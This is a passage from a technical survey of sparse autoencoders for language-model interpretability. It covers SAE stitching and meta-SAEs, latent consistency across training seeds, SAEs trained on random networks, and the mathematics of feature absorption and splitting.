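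$$\|\mathbf{r} - f\mathbf{d}\|^2 - \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d})$$

If the smaller SAE missed this part of the activation completely, $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is about $f$, and adding the latent reduces the error by about $f^2$. If the smaller SAE had already reconstructed it, $\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is about 0, and the error rises by about $f^2$ because the stitched SAE now includes that part twice.

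Leask and colleagues call the helpful latents *novel latents* and those that duplicate existing content *reconstruction latents*. Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they compared each latent in the larger SAE with the smaller SAE's latent that had the most similar decoder direction. They classed the larger SAE's latent as novel if the cosine similarity was below a threshold, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 because, when they added latents one at a time, those below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and those above tended to increase it. For Gemma, this change came at about 0.4.

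One novel latent in the 1,536-latent SAE is active on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the 768-latent SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises from 2.70 on other inputs to 3.29 on inputs where the "make sure" latent is active. The larger SAE's error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

In total, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents (43%) fell below the threshold. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the improvement from switching to the larger SAE. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above the threshold, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to account for most of the 657.

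Adding reconstruction latents to the smaller SAE would duplicate what it already has, so Leask and colleagues used them to replace the latents they resemble. They linked a latent in one SAE to a latent in the other whenever the similarity was above the threshold. Each connected set of latents can then be swapped as a group, with the latents from the larger SAE replacing those from the smaller. A group may contain one latent from each SAE, or one from the smaller SAE and several narrower ones from the larger, as in feature splitting. But some latents in the larger SAE were linked to more than one latent in the smaller, which suggests composition.

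The researchers could turn the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one step by step, first adding the novel latents and then swapping these groups, and could continue up to 12,288 latents. Adding novel latents raised L0, and swapping lowered it. The error fell on average in both stages, although most swaps increased it slightly when tested individually. The swaps therefore mainly made the description sparser while keeping much the same information. The procedure also worked on the two Gemma SAEs, and a workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, found novel and reconstruction latents in Pythia-410M, another small language model.

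### How much is really new

The share of novel latents depends on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask said they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". In their summary, they put the share at about 35%, lower than the 43% for the pair above. In the coloured shapes example, a small change in the threshold reclassifies all nine new latents. The similarity between "blue square" and "blue" is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707, so at a threshold of 0.7 all nine coloured shapes are reconstruction latents, and one swap exchanges the six old latents for them. Raising the threshold to 0.71 makes all nine novel, although the six old latents already reconstruct every activation perfectly.

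Raising or lowering the threshold slightly would not solve the problem. A latent for a combination of three independent properties, such as "large blue square", has a similarity of only about 0.58 with each of them, so it would still count as novel. The effect on reconstruction error is a better guide, because adding "large blue square" to a dictionary that already represents size, colour and shape makes the reconstruction worse. For GPT-2, the two tests agreed on most latents but not all, so some of the 657 are probably combinations of latents that the smaller SAE already had.

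Differences in sparsity also complicate the comparison. Bussmann and Leask built hybrid dictionaries by collecting novel latents from SAEs of several sizes and retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But hybrids also use many more latents at once. One with 10,485 latents had an average of 109.7 active, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Weakening the sparsity penalty can also reduce error without changing the dictionary size. The smaller SAE may therefore have missed some of the "novel" information because of its sparsity penalty, and a 768-latent SAE with a weaker penalty might have captured part of it.

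These problems make the percentages unreliable, but the small dictionaries are still incomplete. Adding the "make sure" latent, or many others like it, to the smaller SAE reduces the error, which would not happen if that SAE already represented the same information. Stitching shows that each dictionary size up to 6,144 lacks information that the next size captures. It cannot rule out that a much larger dictionary is complete, but the error falls steadily across the sizes tested, with no sign of a complete one.

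The 768-latent SAE and the 1,536-latent SAE each have a latent for the word "with", and these two latents have a similarity of 0.99. Discovering a latent for "make sure" in the larger SAE therefore gives no reason to doubt the latent for "with". The reconstruction latents pose a bigger problem for realism, because some of them combine several latents from the smaller SAE into one.

### Breaking latents into meta-latents

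If latents in a large dictionary are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues tried this by training an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*. An ordinary SAE describes an activation as a sum of a few latents. A meta-SAE describes a latent's decoder direction as a sum of a few *meta-latents*:

$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{j} g_{ij}\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

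Here $\mathbf{m}_j$ is the direction of meta-latent *j*, $g_{ij}$ is the amount of it in latent *i*, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. The researchers trained 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE, with an average of about four active for each direction. Because there are far fewer meta-latents than latents, most meta-latents have to help describe many different latents.

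A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. Being a scientist is plausibly part of the concept of Einstein, but the initial letter is a property of the word. A latent for the Android operating system had a component for Californian cities, which are more an association with Android than a part of the concept.

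To test the decompositions systematically, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. They then showed it the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents. Someone who knows only that a latent relates to science and Germany can pick out the Einstein latent if the others are about topics like punctuation and football. The descriptions of the meta-latents also drew on all the latents that contained them, including the one being tested. The result shows that meta-latents carry information about a latent's topic, but a different decomposition might score as well.

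Many of the 2,304 meta-latents closely resemble latents in a 3,072-latent SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the most similar directions from an ordinary SAE of similar size, and retraining the encoder, made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. So the latents of a large dictionary are to a considerable extent combinations of latents from a small one.

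The meta-SAE result is a serious difficulty for the view that larger dictionaries approach a set of atomic features. On that view, narrow latents should be the elements and broad latents blurred versions of them. The meta-SAE suggests that, in many cases, the broad latents are the elements and the narrow ones are built from them. But if latents from the small dictionary, such as "scientist" and "German", reappear as components of the larger dictionary's latents, a realist can count that as evidence that they describe something stable in GPT-2's activations.

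The meta-SAE explained only 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition was far from exact. If a direction of length 1 is reconstructed as well as the average and the offset is negligible, the angle between it and its best reconstruction is about 42 degrees, because the cosine is $\sqrt{0.5547} \approx 0.74$. In the coloured-shapes example, by contrast, "blue" and "square" account for all of "blue square". The unexplained part of the Einstein latent could be noise or further shared components that a larger meta-SAE would find. It could also be whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case the latent is more than a combination of shared components.

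Even an exact decomposition would show only that a direction is a combination of others, not that the network uses those components separately. In Bushnaq's hypothetical model, each animal's direction is a mixture of attribute directions, but some circuits use the "elephant" direction as a unit. A meta-SAE would correctly find the attributes but could not detect those circuits, because its only input is decoder directions. Its results are therefore evidence against atomicity, but they don't establish whether the network has and uses a feature for Einstein.

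The analyst must also choose a dictionary size for a meta-SAE, so there is no more reason to treat its components as final than the original latents. Leask and colleagues were uncertain whether canonical units exist and did not claim to have found them. They concluded that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce such units, and advised choosing the size that suits the task. In their tests, the size at which a single latent best predicted a property such as a text's language or sentiment varied across datasets.

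### Evidence from larger models

Leask and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend parts of the work to larger models, but none of those discussed here repeats the stitching experiment.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, includes results for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and dictionaries from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Larger dictionaries scored worse on feature absorption and on two tests in which researchers switch off selected latents to remove particular information from a classifier's decisions. A realist who treats dictionary size as resolution has to explain why higher resolution makes these scores worse.

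The follow-up closest to the original meta-SAE experiment is by Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, who asked whether training can make latents harder to decompose. Levinson trained an SAE of 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE, and added a penalty for each latent that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct:

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

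Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty is close to 1 for a latent that is almost entirely a combination of shared components and close to 0 for one that the meta-SAE cannot reconstruct.

The gains were modest. With the best settings, correlations between when different latents were active fell by 7.5%, and an automated interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. Reconstruction error increased by 9.3%. The 7.5% may overstate the improvement because it compares the new SAE with only one ordinary SAE. Four other ordinary SAEs had lower correlations than that one, and if the measurements are comparable, the improvement over their average is only about 2%. With a much stronger penalty, the correlations increased.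 On the larger Gemma 2 9B, only one of six settings clearly improved interpretability, and Levinson described these results as only directional because training had not finished.

The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", whereas the penalised SAE had one for "too" meaning "excessively" and another for "too" meaning "also". A penalty meant to prevent composition had therefore split a latent without any increase in dictionary size. This split separated two meanings that share a spelling, which looks like progress towards the right units. So splitting does not always lead away from atomic features, and dictionary size is not the only setting that causes it. Levinson also accepted that a latent for Einstein might be worth keeping even though it can be decomposed.

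Public SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents are available for Gemma 3, a newer family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that smaller SAEs of this type tend to have broad latents that are useful in many contexts, while larger ones add more specific concepts. This resembles the earlier findings but is not an independent replication, because these SAEs use a training method called Matryoshka that encourages broad latents to come first. It does so by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own.

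Some findings hardly depend on dictionary size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared how changing a text's script, wording, language or meaning affects the latents of SAEs for Gemma 3 27B. Script had the largest effect, followed by wording, language and meaning. With a dictionary 16 times as large, the order was the same and the pattern across the model's layers was nearly identical. The choice of dictionary size can therefore change individual latents while leaving larger patterns among them intact. This agreement does not establish that the patterns come from what the network has learned, because both dictionaries describe activations produced by the same texts.

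## Repeated training at one size and training on random networks

The latents an SAE learns depend on its dictionary size and also on its *seed*, an arbitrarily chosen number that determines the random weights at the start of training. The telescope comparison does not explain differences between seeds, because two telescopes of equal power should show the same stars. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared at one size learned similar latents, but other SAEs of equal size differ much more.

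### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and changed only the random seed.

Latents have no fixed order, so the fifth latent in one SAE may correspond to the nine-thousandth in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama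 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Many of the unshared latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, are still interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responds to characters inside longer words, so a researcher who trained only that SAE might never have found the country-name latent. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

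The shared fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or let more latents be active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose think these effects help explain why earlier work on GPT-2 found over 90% agreement, since those SAEs used an L1 penalty and had fewer latents. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of what the model uses.

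### The case that consistency can be high

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard measure of an SAE's quality, because otherwise the work of interpreting latents has to start again with every new run. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity of paired decoder directions under the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$:

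$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order and sign. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80.

The average of 0.80 is consistent with the 42%, because the 42% is the share of latents that pass a threshold. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and reported the ones with the highest score, so 0.80 is closer to what a tuned SAE can reach than to what an analyst should expect.

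Agreement depends heavily on how often a latent is active. The rarest latents, active at most about twice per million tokens, averaged a similarity of 0.51 to their partners, while the most frequent averaged 0.96. Pairs with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated how alike the descriptions of paired latents were on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs with the least similar directions averaged 1.7.

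Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, the reverse of what Paulo and Belrose had found. A much larger experiment supports Paulo and Belrose's result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. For L1 SAEs with a similar number of active latents, the figures were 81% and 0.3%. However, the L1 SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. Latents that are never active may explain part of the disagreement between the studies, since they learn little from the data and L1 SAEs can have many of them.

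### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

If runs disagree because decoder directions can point anywhere, restricting the directions might help. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed such a restriction in *Archetypal SAE* and reported more stable dictionaries for vision models. Each decoder direction must be a weighted average of fixed reference points taken from the activations, with positive weights that add up to 1. The reference points are usually the centres of k-means clusters in the data. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average.

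Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, object that the archetypal SAEs in this comparison began with identical decoders, because every run starts with its directions at the same cluster centres. Ordinary SAEs start from unrelated random directions. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start apart move closer together.

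They tested the objection by starting an ordinary TopK SAE from the same cluster centres. On activations from a vision model, the average cosine distance between paired directions in two runs was 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.068 for ordinary SAEs that started from the centres. The order was the same on Pythia-160M. They also gave archetypal SAEs random starts and tracked the distance during training, this time from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens it had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary SAEs, so the constraint slowed convergence.

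These tests used one class of images and one layer of one small language model, without a search over training settings, so the archetypal constraint may still help elsewhere. But the objection to the original comparison does not depend on these results. The same problem can arise by accident. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect this explains why another group found good matches between SAEs from neighbouring layers.

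### One dictionary with two codes

Even two runs that learn identical dictionaries can describe the same activation differently. The coloured shapes show how. Suppose that some inputs contain two shapes, and that the activation is the sum of all the colours and shapes present. For a blue square beside a red circle,

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{d}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{square}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{d}_{\text{circle}}$$

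The dictionary of nine coloured shapes can rebuild this activation exactly by giving "blue square" and "red circle" coefficients of $\sqrt{2}$. Giving the same coefficients to "blue circle" and "red square" works equally well, because both pairs combine the same four directions. Both codes have two active latents, the same L1 penalty and no error, so the activation doesn't show which pair of shapes is in the picture.

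A TopK SAE with *k* set to 2 has to choose, and a tiny difference in encoder weights can settle the choice. (The ReLU encoder described earlier for these nine latents would activate all four and rebuild twice the activation.)

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this problem is unavoidable for some dictionaries. For any sufficiently accurate encoder using such a dictionary, there is another that is just as accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. They therefore measured agreement between dictionaries separately from agreement between codes. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the average similarity of paired directions was 0.81, close to Song and colleagues' figure. But of the latents active on the same token in either run, only 40% were active in both. With 40 latents active in each run, that is about 23 in common.

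Nelson and colleagues tried three changes to improve agreement. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty that discourages latents used together from having similar directions, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over several steps. On artificial data whose true directions were independent and random, the three together brought both kinds of agreement above 0.99. On Pythia-160M the results were mixed. Allowing negative coefficients raised the similarity of directions to 0.87 and the overlap of active latents to 0.63, at the cost of slightly higher reconstruction error. Adding the other two changes produced the lowest error of any design but reduced agreement to 0.80 and 0.38, below the ordinary SAE on both measures. So the most accurate description was also the least reproducible one. (Formal conditions for a unique dictionary and code exist, but real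 SAEs meet them only approximately.)

### Networks with random weights

A latent can recur in every run and still reflect the text more than the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore trained SAEs on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. The third version was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

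Their main score measures how well a latent can be described. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. It then sees passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent is active on those tokens. In the larger models, SAEs trained on random networks often scored about as well as those trained on the real network, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction accuracy was often similar too.

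The reason may be quite simple. Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network largely preserves this structure. Multiplying an activation by a random matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

$$\mathbf{W}\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{d}_i)$$

which is a sum of new directions with the same sparse coefficients as before. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that nonlinear layers can preserve this structure as well, and perhaps sharpen it, but they left open how much of the result this explains.

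The trained and random networks did differ in the variety of tokens that activated each latent. In trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, latents from later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing.

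The description score does separate trained from random networks in some settings. Bricken and colleagues had found that it did so for one-layer networks, and Heap and colleagues found a wider gap in their smallest models. Agreement between runs is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred reliably and most hardly ever recurred, although many still had high description scores. High description scores are therefore poor evidence that a network represents a feature, and some of the interpretable latents that once seemed to support realism no longer give it much support. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

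Another test, from 2025, uses *knockoff variables*, a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. The analyst picks a label, such as whether a review is positive, and looks for latents that help predict it. For each latent, the method generates an artificial twin that relates to the other latents in the same way but is produced without using the label. A useless latent has an equal chance of scoring above or below its twin as a predictor, so the number of twins that score higher than their latents estimates how many useless latents scored higher by luck. The analyst can then set the cutoff so that useless latents should make up no more than, say, a tenth of those selected.

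A latent is real in this sense if it carries information about the label that the rest of the dictionary lacks. This is different from being a feature of the network. In the original example, every input has exactly one colour, so "blue" is active exactly when "red" and "green" are not. "Blue" adds no information once the other two are known, so it would fail the test even if the network used it constantly. Whether a latent passes also depends on which other latents are in the dictionary, and therefore on the dictionary size the analyst chooses.

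### Why runs disagree

Poor optimisation is one possible reason that runs learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose point out that the loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and a run may settle in any of them. If this were the whole explanation, better training should make runs learn the same latents, and it does so up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its latents with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%, although their reconstruction scores were already close to the reference. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that hardly ever recur across runs levelled off at about 8%. These runs may still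 be stuck in local optima. The clearest sign would be if improved training reached a solution with a distinctly lower loss from many different seeds.

The loss may instead have many equally good solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Different runs tended to find the plane itself but chose different directions within it, and a given latent there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents in GPT-2 behave somewhat like this. The space they span in one run captures much of the unstable latents in another, and a classifier trained to recognise them by their directions works about as well on a new run. But the resemblance is loose, because these latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and any two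 sets of directions that wide will overlap considerably. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable latents may arise in other ways.

A third possibility is that each run draws a sample from a larger stock of features. The simplest version, in which every feature has the same chance of selection, is false. If each latent had a 42% chance of appearing in any other run, the share missing from all of eight further runs would be

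$$(1 - 0.42)^8 \approx 0.013$$

or about 1%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some latents must therefore be nearly certain to recur while others almost never do. A stock of common features that every run finds and rare ones that few runs find would fit this better. It would also fit the lower agreement for rare latents, and the drop in agreement as dictionaries grow and take in rarer things.

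Stitching could help separate the last two explanations by testing whether an orphan latent from one run is novel to the other SAE or duplicates something it already represents. In a related test, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions only slightly, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency. If the unstable latents do come from a larger stock of features, most of them matter little individually.

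Whether differences between SAEs trained with different seeds count against realism depends on their cause. If the cause is poor optimisation, the fault lies in the training of the SAEs. If there are more features than one SAE learns, each SAE's list is only incomplete. But if many solutions are equally good, some individual latents depend on the seed and nothing in the activations favours them, even though the space the solutions share does not depend on the seed. Nelson and colleagues write that if two SAEs yield different candidate mechanisms, "they surely cannot both be correct". That follows only if there is a single correct list of features, which Bushnaq's hypothetical model does not have.

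SAEs from different training runs can differ even when each one recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known features. The SAEs had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. Each had found nearly all the features, but the surplus latents varied from run to run.

Two SAEs can also agree on latents that don't match the network's own directions. If a network has separate directions for three colours and three shapes, two SAEs with nine latents each may both learn the nine coloured shapes, because they are trained with the same loss, which favours the same combinations. Runs that differ only in seed also share the same text, and training them on different text would remove only that common cause. However, the same loss and procedure produced few stable latents on a random GPT-2,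 so most of the agreement on the trained model must depend on something that training put into its activations. This is evidence for structure in the network, but the SAEs could still have learned combinations of the network's directions, as in the example, rather than the directions themselves.

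## Why the training objective splits and absorbs features

To test whether splitting comes from the SAE rather than the network, researchers need a property that the language model clearly represents and that they can check on every token. They can then see whether a latent that seems to represent the property is active on every token that has it.

### A letter latent that misses some words

Spelling is such a property. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that state the first letters of a few words and end with a new word, whose first letter the model has to supply. They then trained a *linear probe* for each letter on the model's activations at the new word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find one direction in activation space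 that separates, say, words starting with S from all other words. Because it learns from labels, its direction does not depend on dictionary size.

They compared the probes with the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, across many layers and levels of sparsity. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's direction. One or two latents usually stood out, so the SAEs seemed to have learned the letters, though none classified words as well as the probes did. The letter latents in SAEs with low L0 were seldom active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those in SAEs with higher L0 missed fewer but were active on more wrong words.

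Latent 6510 in one SAE for layer 3 is active on most tokens that start with S. It is inactive on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 is active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its coefficient on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's coefficients on other words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does on those words.

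To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set latent 1085 to zero on "short". This reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than zeroing any other latent did. They then removed the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, and the effect almost vanished. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" direction to spell "short", while the SAE had moved that direction into a latent for one word.

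Ordinary splitting is less troublesome than absorption. In another SAE, "starts with L" splits into a latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, and an analyst who finds both has nearly all the L words. Absorption creates exceptions that follow no rule a person would guess. The analyst cannot find them by reading the passages that activate the latent, because the latent does not activate on the missing words.

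Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measure. For each letter, they collect the latent or latents that classify it, adding another only if it clearly improves the result. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these latents. Such a word counts as absorbed if one other latent affects the model's answer much more than the rest do, and if that latent's decoder direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

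Every SAE they tested had some absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on two other small models. The rate rose as dictionary size increased and as L0 fell. Letting more latents be active therefore reduces absorption, but it also makes the letter latents less precise. The measure probably understates absorption, because it ignores words whose first letter is absorbed by several latents together and words on which the letter latent is only weakly active. It also works only up to layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer.

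### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the network has a direction $\mathbf{p}$ for "starts with S" (the parent) and a direction $\mathbf{c}$ for "short" (the child), both of length 1 and at right angles. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so its activation is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, while the activation for other S words contains only $\mathbf{p}$. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs "short" with two coefficients of 1, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$.

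Training can lower this penalty by tilting the child latent's direction towards $\mathbf{p}$ by an amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and reducing the parent latent's coefficient to match:

$$\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c} = (1-\delta)\,\mathbf{p} + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\;\frac{\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{p}}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

The fraction is the child latent's new direction, scaled back to length 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the penalty is now

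$$\lambda\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

which falls steadily from $2\lambda$ at $\delta = 0$ to about $1.41\lambda$ at $\delta = 1$. At that point the parent latent is inactive on "short". Its direction has not changed, so it still rebuilds the other S words as before. The encoder only needs to give the parent latent a negative weight on $\mathbf{c}$. (Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the tilted direction grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving but leads to the same result.)

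The saving is the same as for the blue square, but absorption doesn't require a larger dictionary, as composition did, because two latents still describe two properties. So even an analyst who knew the number of features and chose a dictionary of exactly that size could not prevent absorption.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rarer feature's latent. The other two latents were unaffected.

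Absorption can occur even if the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's coefficient still fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. Varying the strength of the parent feature had a similar effect. On inputs with both features at full strength, the two coefficients were 1.27 and 0.22, for a total of 1.49 instead of 2. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, its latent switched off.

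TopK SAEs have a similar incentive. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rebuilding "short" with one latent instead of two frees a place for another latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. The derivation also suggests why absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. They have more latents for single words, and each of these can take over part of "starts with S".

In an early forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till (2024) argued that the extra latents in a larger dictionary may go to combinations of common features instead of features that a smaller dictionary missed. If features have length 1 and are at right angles, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a latent for a missing feature lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time the feature occurs. A latent for a combination of two features that the SAE already has lowers it by about 0.056 each time both occur.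 The latent for the combination therefore lowers the total loss more if the combination is more than 16 times as common as the missing feature. Many combinations are, such as the word "the" in mathematical prose, one of Till's examples. Till concluded that the splitting in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries was probably due to the SAE and not to how the network's features are arranged.

### Optimal dictionaries have no hierarchies

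The argument so far compares particular dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that any dictionary must meet to be at a local minimum of the loss. The condition limits how similar two latents' directions can be, given when each latent is active.

To state it, let $\bar f_j$ be the average coefficient of latent *j* over all inputs, and define

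$$u_j(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{f_j(\mathbf{x})}{\bar f_j} - 1$$

This number is −1 when latent *j* is inactive and above 0 when its coefficient is above average. Let $\cos\theta_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of latents *i* and *j*. In an optimal dictionary, every latent *i* must satisfy

$$-\left(\cos\theta_{i1}, \ldots, \cos\theta_{im}\right) \in \text{Conv}\left\{\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x}) : f_i(\mathbf{x}) = 0\right\}$$

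where $\mathbf{u}(\mathbf{x})$ lists the values $u_j(\mathbf{x})$ for all *m* latents. Conv stands for the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the points in the braces. For any one pair of latents, the condition requires $-\cos\theta_{ij}$ to lie between the lowest and highest values that $u_j$ takes while latent *i* is inactive.

Unrelated latents easily satisfy this condition. Suppose a "rain" latent is active on 5% of inputs, whether or not a "dog" latent is active, and always has the same coefficient when active. While "dog" is inactive, $u_{\text{rain}}$ takes the values −1 and 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. Every possible value of $-\cos\theta$ lies between these, so the condition allows any similarity between the two directions.

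A "labrador" latent that is active only when "dog" is active fails the condition. When "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is too, so $u_{\text{labrador}}$ is always −1. The condition then requires $-\cos\theta = -1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain two latents with different directions if one is active only when the other is.

The reason is the same as for "short". Training can slightly lower the "dog" coefficient wherever "labrador" is active and tilt the "labrador" direction toward "dog" to make up the difference. Coefficients cannot go below zero, so this works only if "dog" is active wherever "labrador" is, as a hierarchy guarantees. An optimal dictionary therefore has no latent that is active only when another one is.

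Dorrell describes two ways for an SAE to satisfy the condition. It can replace "dog" with a latent for each breed, which is feature splitting. Or it can keep a "dog" latent that is active only on dogs whose breed has no latent, which is absorption. Both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, so absorption is a kind of splitting in which one category contains the remaining dogs.

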